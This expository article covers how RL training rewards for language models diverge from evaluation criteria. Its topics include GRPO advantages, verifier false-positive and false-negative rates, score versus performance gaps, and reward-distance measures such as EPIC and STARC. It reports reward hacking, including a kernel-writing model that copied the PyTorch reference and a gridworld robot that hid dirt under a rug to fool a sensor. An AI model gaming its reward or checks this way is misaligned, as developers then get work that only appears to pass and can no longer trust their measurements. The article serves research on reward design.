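# How far training rewards diverge from the evaluation criterion, and how the gap is measured

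## Training reward, evaluation criterion and semantic correctness

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by scoring its outputs and adjusting the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A computer must be able to apply the scoring rule many thousands of times, and such a rule seldom exists for what developers want, such as true answers, working programs and helpful explanations. They therefore score a proxy, such as whether an answer matches a key, whether a program passes some tests, or what grade another model gives. After training, they evaluate the model, often with a different rule, which is usually an approximation too. The training reward, the evaluation criterion and the actual correctness of an output can therefore all differ from one another.

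### How a reward trains a language model

Researchers call the model in training the policy because it assigns a probability to each possible output. The policy receives a prompt and samples an output. A verifier, the program or model that checks outputs, then returns a number called the reward. The training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights slightly, and the cycle repeats with new prompts.

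One widely used algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how well the policy ought to do on a prompt. GRPO drops the critic and compares outputs with one another. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt, scores them all, and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward of this output − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

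Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the group has 16 outputs, the reward is 1 for a match with the answer key and 0 otherwise, and four outputs match. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each matching output gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. If all 16 match, or none does, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *OR Else* (2026) notes that how much the model can learn from a group depends on the group's size and the diversity of its rewards.

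*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows the method at scale. DeepSeek trained one version by reinforcement learning alone for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 sampled outputs per question. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The training objective also included a small penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model.

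The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the effect of GRPO as making the model more like the answers "marked as correct" and less like the others. The formula has no term for whether an answer is actually correct, so if the answer key marks a wrong answer as correct, GRPO reinforces it exactly as it would a right one.

### Why the reward is nearly always a proxy

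Until recently, rewards for language models usually came from a reward model, a network trained to predict which outputs people prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a variant that replaces the reward model with an automatic check. The check might compare a final answer with a key, run unit tests on a program, or look up a fact in a database. DeepSeek chose such rule-based checks for reasoning tasks because it had found that learned reward models are prone to exploitation in long training runs.

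Such checks are proxy rewards, scores used in training in place of the criterion the developers care about, although writers on RLVR often call them "ground truth", as *Structure Over Scale* (2026) does. A unit test or answer key covers only the inputs or answers that somebody thought to include. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) credits RLVR with avoiding reward model error, but notes that a model may find solutions that pass the check without being correct. A check can also reject a correct solution.

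For some tasks, the training reward can match semantic correctness exactly. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model had to name a whole number that fit a description, such as being between 20 and 80 and divisible by 3 or 5. A short program can check every answer. Few of the tasks people want language models for can be checked this way.

A proxy that tracks the goal well before training may track it badly afterwards, because training searches for whatever raises the proxy. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the familiar version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

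Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward in ways that do not serve, or that damage, the intended goal. *Kevin* (2025), which trains models to write kernels (low-level programs for graphics processors), gives a clear example. The model received a reference implementation in PyTorch, a standard software library, and was supposed to write a replacement. In early experiments, a small model often reused the reference instead, by copying it outright or wrapping it in error-handling code. *Kevin* explains this with the advantage formula. A weak model produces hardly any working kernels, so the hacked ones are likely to be the only outputs in the group with a positive reward. In the 16-output example, a single rewarded output gets an advantage of about +3.87, more than twice what each of four would get. A stronger base model reduced the problem but did not end it. It rewrote the easy operations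 and left the computationally demanding ones in PyTorch, until the researchers gave zero reward to any output that used PyTorch's functional operators.

Reward can also diverge from the goal without any hacking. For example, an honest answer can be scored incorrectly if the answer key is incomplete.

### Three levels in one vocabulary question

Chen and colleagues also trained models on vocabulary questions built from WordNet, a database that groups English words by shared meaning. Each question asks for one English word, given a definition and an example sentence. One worked example gives the definition "something that serves as a model or a basis for making copies" and the sentence "this painting is a copy of the original".

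A language model with 14 billion parameters wrote the answer key, which for this item includes archetype, copy, master, model, original, prototype, specimen, standard and template. The training reward is 1 if an answer is on that list and 0 if it is not. The evaluation criterion is whether the answer is in WordNet's set for this meaning, which consists of archetype, original and pilot. An answer is semantically correct if it carries this meaning in this sentence, but nobody has a list of all the words that do.

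| Answer | Training reward (model-written key) | Evaluation criterion (WordNet) | Right in meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 1 | 1 | yes |
| pilot | 0 | 1 | yes, in a use many speakers would not think of |
| prototype | 1 | 0 | arguably |
| copy | 1 | 0 | no |

The last column rests on ordinary judgement, so readers may disagree with it. For example, Chen and colleagues class "prototype" as a near-synonym that belongs to a different sense, but it looks like a good answer from the definition alone. Because WordNet omits some genuine synonyms, they call their measure synset membership (a synset is one of WordNet's groups of synonyms) rather than semantic correctness.

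In the rows for "prototype" and "copy", the key and the criterion disagree in the same direction, but the key is clearly wrong about one word and perhaps right about the other. A disagreement means that one of the two lists is wrong, but it does not show which. Nor does agreement prove that the lists are right, since a good answer may be missing from both.

Gaps of this kind also occur in ordinary evaluations. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) tests what language models know about early literacy. During its development, many models answered some short-answer items with the same unlisted synonym, which led the researchers to notice that the lists of accepted answers were incomplete. The scoring instructions accept differences in capitalisation, hyphenation and spacing but not synonyms, so these correct answers would have been marked wrong. An omission that affected only one model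 would have been much harder to notice.

### The score gap and the performance gap

Two quantities go by the name of "the gap" between a proxy and a criterion, and it is easy to slide from one to the other. Let P(m) be the mean proxy reward of model m's outputs on some set of questions, and C(m) the mean score of the same outputs on the evaluation criterion, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Then:

score gap of m = P(m) − C(m)

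performance gap = C(model trained on the criterion) − C(model trained on the proxy)

The score gap shows whether a single model's training reward can be trusted. If the training log shows a reward of 0.95 and the model scores 0.70 on the evaluation criterion, the reward overstates its performance by 25 points. The performance gap compares two models that differ only in the reward they were trained on, and measures how much performance was lost by training on the proxy.

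Neither can replace the other, as two hypothetical cases show. In each case, the model answers 100 questions once each.

In the first case, the answer key accepts any answer on 25 hard questions and is accurate on the other 75. The proxy-trained model gets 70 of the 75 right and none of the hard ones, so it is rewarded on 95 questions but meets the criterion on 70. A model trained on the criterion also gets 70 of the 75 right, and it learns 2 of the hard ones.

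In the second case, the answer key is incomplete. For 20 questions, it lists only words that the model never produces, so every output earns zero reward, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from those questions. On the other 80, the model gives 70 answers that are correct under both the key and the criterion, and 2 that are correct only under the key. A model trained on the criterion gets the same 70 right and also learns to answer all of the first 20.

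| | Proxy reward, proxy-trained model | Criterion score, proxy-trained model | Criterion score, criterion-trained model | Score gap | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous key | 95 | 70 | 72 | 25 | 2 |
| Key with holes | 72 | 70 | 90 | 2 | 20 |

The generous key makes the training log misleading but does almost no harm to the model. The key with holes produces a much worse model, even though its training log looks accurate. The score gap doesn't show this damage because the 20 lost questions count as zero on both scales.

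A small score gap is also weak evidence that the reward and the criterion agree, because errors in opposite directions cancel. For rewards of 0 or 1, the score gap equals the share of outputs that earn reward but fail the criterion, minus the share that satisfy the criterion but earn no reward. If both shares are ten percentage points, the gap is zero. If the answer key is so strict that the second share exceeds the first, the gap is negative.

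The vocabulary experiment resembles the key with holes. Chen and colleagues report that 72.6% of the answers from the model trained on the model-written key were in WordNet's set, compared with 91.1% for an otherwise identical model trained on WordNet's set itself, a performance gap of 18.5 points. They do not report a score gap, but their other figures imply one of about 5 points. About 12% of the proxy-trained model's WordNet-valid answers earned no reward, and about 18% of its rewarded answers were not WordNet-valid, so its mean proxy reward was about 0.78, compared with a criterion score of 0.726. An audit that only compared these two scores would have missed most of the 18.5-point loss in performance.

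Measuring the harm from training on a proxy requires comparing the model with an otherwise identical one trained on the evaluation criterion. Comparing it with the untrained model can mislead. In the same experiment, the untrained model scored 56.7%, so training on the faulty key looks like a success, with a gain of 16 points. Such gains are weak evidence of a reward's quality. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an early version of the open model OLMo-2 on randomly assigned rewards, and in the best of 16 runs its accuracy rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. The mean gain was only 4.5 points, but large improvements sometimes accompanied a reward that carried no information about correctness.

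Anyone with a trained model and two scoring rules can quickly compute a score gap, but measuring a performance gap takes a second training run with the criterion as the reward. A developer who could practically train on the criterion would usually have done so from the start. Measured performance gaps therefore come mostly from experiments in which researchers had a good criterion and deliberately trained on a worse reward.

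### A cleaning robot whose score gap can be counted

In language tasks, researchers estimate the score gap from samples. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a toy world small enough that the gap can be measured exactly. ("Specification gaming" is another name for reward hacking.) A simulated robot moves on a 5 by 5 grid, where four cells hold dirt and one holds a disposal bin. The robot can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and drop it in the bin, or it can cover the dirt with a rug. An episode lasts 40 steps.

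The proxy reward is a sensor's count of the cells that do not appear dirty, while the true reward counts deliveries of dirt to the bin. The sensor reads a cell as clean whether the robot has covered it with a rug or vacuumed up its dirt, but only the longer route, vacuuming and delivering, gets dirt into the bin. The proxy reward also rises at pickup, so the robot keeps the reward even if it never delivers the dirt.

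Osei defines a cost that counts these evasions, adding one for every unit the robot covers and one if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Over any episode, then,

proxy total = true total + cost total

where the proxy total is the overall rise in the sensor reading. The proof goes unit by unit. A delivered unit adds 1 to the proxy and 1 to the true total. A covered unit adds 1 to the proxy and 1 to the cost, and so does a unit that the robot picks up and never delivers. A unit it leaves alone adds nothing anywhere. The cost is therefore the score gap, in units of dirt. This is bookkeeping more than discovery, since Osei chose the cost to include everything that raises the reading without a delivery. It also depends on the robot carrying only one unit at a time. But it does mean that an observer who sees the sensor and counts the evasions can work out the deliveries without watching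 the bin.

Osei trained one agent on the sensor reading alone, and another on the sensor reading with a penalty for each unit of cost.

| Agent | Proxy total | True total | Cost total | Final sensor reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the proxy alone | 2 | 0 | 2 | 23 |
| Trained with the cost penalty | 3 | 2 | 1 | 23 |

The proxy-trained agent covered two units and delivered none, which gives 2 = 0 + 2. The constrained agent delivered two, which gives 3 = 2 + 1. The sensor's final reading was the same for both agents.

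Osei's figures are not fully consistent. With 24 cells besides the bin and four of them dirty, the reading starts at 20, so a final reading of 23 implies a rise of 3. That matches the total for the constrained agent but not for the proxy-trained one, which Osei gives as 2. The constrained agent also covered nothing, so its one unit of cost must be dirt that it picked up and never delivered, yet Osei describes its final policy as free of abandonment. Neither inconsistency changes the direction of the result, but both matter more than usual because this is a demonstration of exact accounting.

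The evidence is also limited. Osei reports each trained agent from a single training run on one fixed layout, so we can't tell how the results would change with another run or another arrangement of dirt. The two agents also differed in more than the penalty. The constrained agent trained for 800 episodes and the other for 500, and half of each of its training batches came from demonstrations of honest cleaning, which may account for some of its deliveries.

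Osei's figures for 20 random layouts come from two hand-coded policies, one that always covers dirt and one that always delivers it. The covering policy averaged a final reading of 24.0 with no deliveries, and the delivering policy averaged 23.9 with 3.6 deliveries out of a possible four. These results show that the sensor does not distinguish concealment from cleaning on many layouts, but they do not show that a trained agent would learn to conceal on all of them.

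The performance gap in the gridworld cannot be calculated because Osei did not train an agent on the true reward. The proxy-trained agent delivered nothing, but it is unknown how many units an otherwise identical agent would have delivered if rewarded for deliveries. It might have delivered fewer than four, because the constrained agent delivered only two even with demonstrations to learn from.

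## Measuring disagreement between two rewards before training

Measuring a performance gap takes two training runs, so developers would like to predict the gap from the two rewards alone. They can score a fixed set of outputs with both rewards and count the disagreements. If they can write both rewards as functions, they can also compute a distance between them, and some distances give an upper bound on how much performance a policy can lose by training on the wrong reward.

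### Error rates of a yes-or-no check

Suppose the verifier and the criterion both give every output either 0 or 1. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of outputs failing the criterion that the verifier accepts. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of outputs meeting the criterion that it rejects. The Youden index combines the two:

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

A perfect check has J = 1. A check that accepts everything has an FPR of 1 and an FNR of 0, so J = 0. A coin flip also gives J = 0. If J is negative, the check accepts a larger share of the wrong outputs than of the right ones.

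"Right" and "wrong" here are defined by the criterion, so the rates depend on which criterion the developers choose. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, gives the example of a correct final answer reached through flawed steps. Accepting that answer is a false positive if the criterion includes valid reasoning, but not an error if the criterion covers only the final answer.

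The score gap is the share of outputs that the verifier wrongly rewards minus the share that it wrongly rejects. If p is the model's true accuracy, the share of its outputs that meet the criterion, then

score gap = FPR(1 − p) − FNR·p

Take a verifier with an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.1, and a model that gets 200 of 300 answers right. The verifier rejects 20 of the 200 right answers and accepts 20 of the 100 wrong ones. It therefore rewards 200 answers, exactly as many as are right, and the score gap is zero. But it has misjudged 40 answers, or 13.3%. With the same verifier and other models, the gap changes size and sign:

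| True accuracy p | Mean proxy reward | Score gap | Outputs misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.43 | +0.10 | 16.7% |
| 2/3 | 0.67 | 0 | 13.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | −0.07 | 11.0% |

A real verifier's false positives and false negatives can nearly cancel in the average score. Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model verifier with a false positive rate of 33.6% and a false negative rate of 16.2% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. For a model with an accuracy of two thirds, those rates imply a score gap of only 0.4 points, even though the verifier misjudges 22% of outputs.

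Rearranging the formula gives a mean proxy reward of FPR + J·p. With J = 0.7, a model that improves by 10 points on the criterion gains only 7 on the proxy, but a better model still gets a higher reward. This holds only if the error rates are the same for both models, and often they aren't. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier without access to a reference answer rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Its false positive rate rose from 0.32 to 0.83 as the model writing the responses got stronger. Error rates also depend on how the verifier is configured. Four set-ups of widely used mathematics checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of the same mathematically equivalent rewrites of the reference answer.

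Some studies report precision, the share of accepted outputs that are right, but precision alone doesn't determine the FPR. In the vocabulary experiment of Chen and colleagues, about 18% of the rewarded answers were outside WordNet's set, so precision was about 82%. However, only 27% of the model's answers were wrong, and the published figures imply that the key accepted about 51% of those. With an FNR of 12%, that FPR gives a Youden index of only 0.37.

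### Ranking accuracy

Many rewards are grades on an arbitrary scale, so the difference between two rewards' scores is meaningless. Developers instead take pairs of outputs for the same prompt and measure how often the proxy and the criterion prefer the same one. This rate is called ranking accuracy, and random guessing would score 50%. Reward models are usually tested this way, with human preferences as the criterion.

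Developers want to know how much lower a policy will score on the criterion if they train it on the proxy. This loss, called regret, is the best achievable score on the criterion minus the proxy-trained policy's score, often divided by the range between the best and worst achievable scores. A performance gap is a practical version of regret that replaces the best achievable score with the score of a model trained on the criterion.

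Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested whether ranking accuracy predicts regret. They trained ten reward models from the open 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the same preference data, but randomly reversed a different share of the labels for each one. They used each reward model in turn as the criterion and the other nine as proxies, giving 90 pairs. They then optimised a Llama 3 policy for each reward model in two ways. The first was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged. They sampled 1,280 responses to each of 2,733 prompts and kept the one the reward model scored highest. The second was PPO without a KL penalty.

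Their measure of loss is the share of the possible gain that survives training on the proxy:

share kept = (C(proxy-trained) − C(untrained)) / (C(criterion-trained) − C(untrained))

Although this score is used to measure regret, a higher value means less loss. The vocabulary model from the previous section would get (72.6 − 56.7) / (91.1 − 56.7), or 46%.

More accurate proxies tended to preserve more of the gain. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and preserved gain, which equals 1 when the two rankings agree completely, was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the link weak, which seems harsh for correlations of that size. Their better evidence is that proxies with similar accuracy produced policies with quite different losses. Under PPO, the policy trained on the most accurate proxy had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.52, about what it would get by always ranking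 second of nine.

The correlations are also less certain than 90 pairs would suggest, because the pairs reuse the same ten reward models and ten policies per method. In a separate comparison of KL penalties, Wen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.48 for PPO without a penalty, apparently the same setting that gave 0.61. Random label reversals are also a mild kind of error. Accuracy predicted regret much less well when the reward models differed in their training data than when they differed in size.

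Part of the explanation is that ranking accuracy counts every pair equally, while optimisation pushes the policy towards outputs that the proxy scores highly. Misranking two poor outputs hardly matters if the trained policy produces neither. For PPO, accuracy predicted regret best on pairs that compared a highly ranked response with a middling one. For best-of-n, which optimises less aggressively, the most useful pairs compared a middling response with a poor one. Collecting five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation only slightly, from about 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and to 0.67 for PPO.

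Wen and colleagues also modelled the proxy as the criterion plus independent random noise, both normally distributed. In this model, accuracy determines the loss exactly. For example, if the noise has the same spread as the criterion's scores, ranking accuracy is 75% and each point gained on the proxy brings half a point on the criterion. The actual reward models did not follow this relationship, so their errors evidently had more structure than random noise. With one of them as the criterion, the criterion score hardly fell as best-of-n optimisation intensified, but with another it fell for nearly every proxy, including proxies of similar accuracy.

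### When a proxy can never mislead

One could ask for more than a good correlation, namely a proxy that is safe however training proceeds. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this precise. Let P(m) and C(m) now stand for the expected total proxy reward and criterion reward of policy m. A pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies a and b with

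P(a) < P(b) and C(a) > C(b)

Moving from a to b then raises the proxy and lowers the criterion. If no two such policies exist, the pair is unhackable.

They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 on the criterion. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, since it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together. A proxy that ignores fine differences in value may or may not be hackable, depending on the numbers. Giving 1 for each room is unhackable if the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but hackable if the kitchen is worth 3, because the proxy then scores cleaning the attic and bedroom (2.5 on the criterion) above cleaning the kitchen alone.

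Even the safe cases fail once the robot can act at random. An example is the earlier proxy that gives reward only for cleaning the attic and bedroom. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing otherwise has an expected score of 0.5 on both the proxy and the criterion. A robot that always cleans the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the criterion. The proxy therefore ranks the first robot higher, even though the second does better on the criterion.

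Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies that may act at random, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same total. The argument is simplest for policies that can toss a weighted coin at the start and then follow either the best policy or the worst. As the coin's weight shifts towards the best policy, the expected total rises in a straight line on both rewards. For any other policy x, some weight matches x on the proxy, and some weight matches it on the criterion. If the two weights differ, a coin weighted halfway between them beats x on one reward and loses to it on the other, so the pair is hackable. An unhackable pair must therefore have equal weights for every x, so both rewards rank all policies the same way. The result also holds among near-optimal policies, so ruling out policies that do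 badly on the proxy doesn't help.

Language models sample their outputs, so the relevant case for them is that of stochastic policies. If an answer key and a criterion each accept some answers to a question and reject others, the pair is hackable whenever they disagree about even one possible answer. Nearly every practical proxy is therefore hackable, and the definition does not distinguish good proxies from bad ones.

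Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. A policy with a low proxy reward and a very high criterion reward makes a pair hackable even if training would never find that policy. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, which considers only proxies that correlate with the criterion to begin with. Such a proxy is hackable if the best policy by the proxy does worse on the criterion than a reference policy, such as the model before training. A proxy that brings any improvement over the reference policy therefore passes, even if training on the criterion itself would have brought much more.

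### EPIC: comparing rewards without training a policy

A graded measure needs a distance between reward functions. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) explain why summing the squared differences between two rewards at every step fails. Multiplying a reward by a thousand puts it far from the original, even though it still ranks policies the same way. A tiny reward and its negative are very close together, even though they rank policies in opposite orders.

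Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores such irrelevant differences. Computing it takes three steps.

1. Remove shaping. Shaping adds a bonus for entering a promising state and takes it back on leaving, as when a maze pays the agent for each step towards the exit and charges it for each step away. Over a long run the bonuses cancel, apart from an amount fixed by the starting point, so the best policy stays the same. EPIC replaces the reward R(s, a, s′), for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′, with R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]. The capital letters are randomly drawn states and actions, E is the average over them, and γ is the discount on later rewards. If shaping raised the reward for entering s′, it lowered the rewards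 for leaving s′ to match, and adding these back cancels the bonus.

2. Normalise. EPIC puts both rewards on a common scale, so that multiplying one of them by a positive number or adding a constant has no effect.

3. Compare. EPIC computes the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a sample of transitions, and turns it into the distance √((1 − ρ)/2). This is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for exact opposites.

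The last two steps also apply to the earlier yes-or-no check. When the model's accuracy is two thirds, the correlation between verifier and criterion is 0.7 and the distance is about 0.39, even though the score gap is zero.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a simulated maze where an agent has to get around a wall. They trained policies on several learned rewards and scored the policies on the true reward, averaging over nine training seeds. Two learned rewards with EPIC distances of 0.036 and 0.069 from the true reward produced policies that scored −5.47 and −5.57, close to the −5.19 scored by a policy trained on the true reward. Two others, with distances of 0.57 and 0.78, produced policies that scored about −27 and −31.

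They also built a reward, "Mirage", to defeat the method. It equals the true reward except near one spot that random exploration seldom reaches, where it is higher than at the real goal. On transitions from random exploration, Mirage was only 0.017 from the true reward, closer than any of the learned rewards, but the policy trained on it scored −30.4. Adding transitions from an expert policy raised the distance to 0.397. A comparison can only detect disagreements that appear in its sample, and training may lead the policy to others.

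Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret:

regret ≤ 16 · K · size of the criterion reward · EPIC distance / (1 − γ)

K measures how well the sample covers what the best policies do. If one of these policies makes some transition a hundred times as often as that transition appears in the sample, K is at least 100.

### STARC: bounds in both directions

The bound is correct, but Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) argue in *STARC* that it measures the loss against the wrong quantity, the size of the criterion rewards, which can be huge even when policies hardly differ in total reward. Shaping, for example, inflates the rewards without giving any policy an advantage. If the best and worst policies differ by 1 unit in total reward and the proxy-trained policy loses 0.9 units, a guarantee that the loss stays below 50 units still holds, even though the policy has lost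 90% of what it could lose. Skalse and colleagues therefore measure regret as a fraction of the difference in total reward between the best and worst policies, and prove that no constant multiple of the EPIC distance bounds that fraction.

A large EPIC distance isn't conclusive either, since two rewards can rank all policies identically and still be some distance apart. This can happen when transitions are random. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. A reward of 2 for the first state and 0 for the second has the same average as a reward of 1 for both, so switching between them doesn't change any policy's expected return, but the EPIC distance between them isn't zero.

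STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that removes this difference as well as shaping. One version replaces each reward with its average over the possible next states, then subtracts the value of the current state and adds the discounted value of the next state, both computed for a fixed policy. It then rescales the two rewards and measures the distance between them. The distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate use a version that ranges from 0 to 1.

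Skalse and colleagues prove two guarantees for every STARC distance d. The first is an upper bound. If the proxy rates policy b at least as highly as policy a, then

C(a) − C(b) ≤ U · (max C − min C) · d

where U is a constant for the given environment. A small distance therefore limits the loss from any change that the proxy approves of, including changes between two mediocre policies. The second guarantee runs the other way. For some pair of policies a and b, with the proxy again rating b at least as highly, the loss is at least L · (max C − min C) · d, with L another positive constant. So a small distance is both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case regret. EPIC gives no lower bound of this kind.

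In tests on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the comparable version of STARC. The margin depends on how the rewards are normalised and compared, and with one poor choice EPIC's correlation dropped to 0.052. Estimating STARC from samples is also noisy. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, when it should have been 0. The estimate for the exact opposite of the true reward was 1.71. Such estimates can rank proxies, but they can't be used directly in the bound. None of these experiments tested EPIC or STARC on language models.

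### Why a worst-case bound can be far from the gap in a real run

The constants alone can make a bound useless. For example, a world might have 25 states, 4 actions, a discount of 0.99, and rewards between −1 and 1 with a typical size of 1. If the sample covers all transitions evenly, K in Gleave and colleagues' theorem can be as large as 25 × 25 × 4 = 2,500. The EPIC bound on regret is then 4 million times the distance. Total reward in this world runs from −100 to 100, so no policy can lose more than 200, and the bound is uninformative unless the distance is below 0.00005. In the maze experiment, rewards at hundreds of times that distance from the true reward still produced good policies.

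A bound on worst-case regret also has to cover policies that training would never produce. Suppose the answer key for one question accepts every correct answer and, by mistake, one wrong answer. A policy that always gives that wrong answer earns full proxy reward but scores zero on the criterion, so the worst-case regret is the criterion's entire range. A key that accepts every answer has the same worst-case regret. The key in the vocabulary experiment accepted many wrong answers, yet the model trained on it still improved.

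How close a real run comes to the worst case depends on which reward errors the model encounters and how often. Training has little chance to reinforce the one wrong answer that the key accepts if the model almost never gives it, but if a tenth of the model's samples give that answer from the start, each of those samples earns full reward.

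## How reward errors change what a model learns

One GRPO update is enough to show how a faulty check changes a model. Let r* be the criterion's verdict on an output, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Suppose the verifier's errors depend on r* and on nothing else. A right output then earns the reward with probability 1 − FNR, and a wrong one with probability FPR. A single line covers both cases:

expected reward = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR)·r* = FPR + J·r*

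If a share p of the group's outputs is right, the group's average reward is, as before, FPR + J·p on average. GRPO subtracts it, which leaves

expected reward − group average = J·(r* − p)

The false positive rate cancels as a separate term because a bonus given to right and wrong outputs alike doesn't help the model tell them apart. The remaining signal is that of a perfect check multiplied by J. For the earlier verifier, with an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.1, and a model that is right half the time, right outputs score on average 0.35 above the group mean and wrong ones 0.35 below it. With a perfect check, both differences would be 0.5.

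GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, σ, so the difference in advantage between right and wrong outputs becomes J/σ. The errors change σ as well, since the rewards now average q = FPR + J·p and, in a large group, σ = √(q(1 − q)). For the same verifier:

| True accuracy p | J/σ, perfect check | J/σ, faulty check | Signal left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.33 | 1.58 | 47% |
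| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 3.33 | 1.86 | 56% |

When nearly all outputs are correct, or nearly all are wrong, a perfect check produces nearly uniform rewards, and the division magnifies the few exceptions. Errors make the rewards less uniform, which removes much of that magnification. On very hard and very easy prompts, this verifier therefore weakens the training signal more than J alone would suggest.

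### Random errors and the sign of J

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this signal into an equation for the whole course of training. They treat a prompt as a choice among a few ways of answering, some right and some wrong, and work out how GRPO moves probability between them. In the simplest case, with one right way and one wrong way, accuracy changes at the rate

learning rate × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

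One factor of p(1 − p) appears because an update depends on comparing right outputs with wrong ones. The other appears because the same change in the model's internal scores changes a probability less when that probability is already close to 0 or 1.

Everything in this expression except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether accuracy rises or falls. If J is positive, accuracy climbs towards 100% even when the signal is weak, and the errors only slow it down. This is what Rad and colleagues mean by "rate, not fate". If J is zero, accuracy doesn't change systematically. If J is negative, wrong outputs receive higher rewards on average than right ones, and training drives accuracy towards zero. If the model never answers a prompt correctly, its accuracy on that prompt stays at zero regardless of the verifier.

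To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python tasks. They treated a test suite's verdicts as correct and flipped them at chosen rates, independently for each output. They did five runs of 1,410 steps at each setting, with no KL penalty. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

| J | FPR | FNR | Accuracy after training |
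|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The sign of J correctly predicted whether accuracy rose or fell in every run. The experiment provides much less evidence about the long-run outcome, which Rad and colleagues leave open, because training stopped while the noisy runs were still behind. Accuracy at J = −0.1 also fell much faster than the theory predicts. At the starting accuracy, the formula predicts that this run would change about an eighth as fast as the run with only false negatives, yet it lost 12.6 points while the other gained 3.2. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing models write longer answers, which hit the length limit and earn zero whether or not they were on course to be correct. That would lower the effective J further.

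The two rows with J = 0.3 suggest that false positives do more damage than false negatives. The J/σ term offers an explanation. At an accuracy of 12.8%, it is 1.56 for the check with only false negatives and 0.68 for the check with only false positives. The first check rewards few outputs, all of them right, while only about 17% of the outputs rewarded by the second are right. Rad and colleagues connect the finding with their result that the error rate eventually shrinks as 1/t² when there are no false negatives and as 1/t when there are. That is a weaker explanation, because it implies that false positives are the less damaging kind of error late in training. Above 50% accuracy, the check with only false positives has the higher J/σ, so the finding may hold only for tasks that the model mostly fails, although average accuracy hides a lot of variation between prompts.

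A KL penalty changes the theory's conclusion, because training settles where the pull back towards the starting model balances the reward. When J is smaller, the two balance earlier, so random errors lower the final accuracy and longer training doesn't make up the loss. Gupta and Joshi use this to explain why a study with a KL penalty and a fixed budget found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points from random flips. J does not explain another case in their survey. With the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% without flips, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped (J = 0.4).

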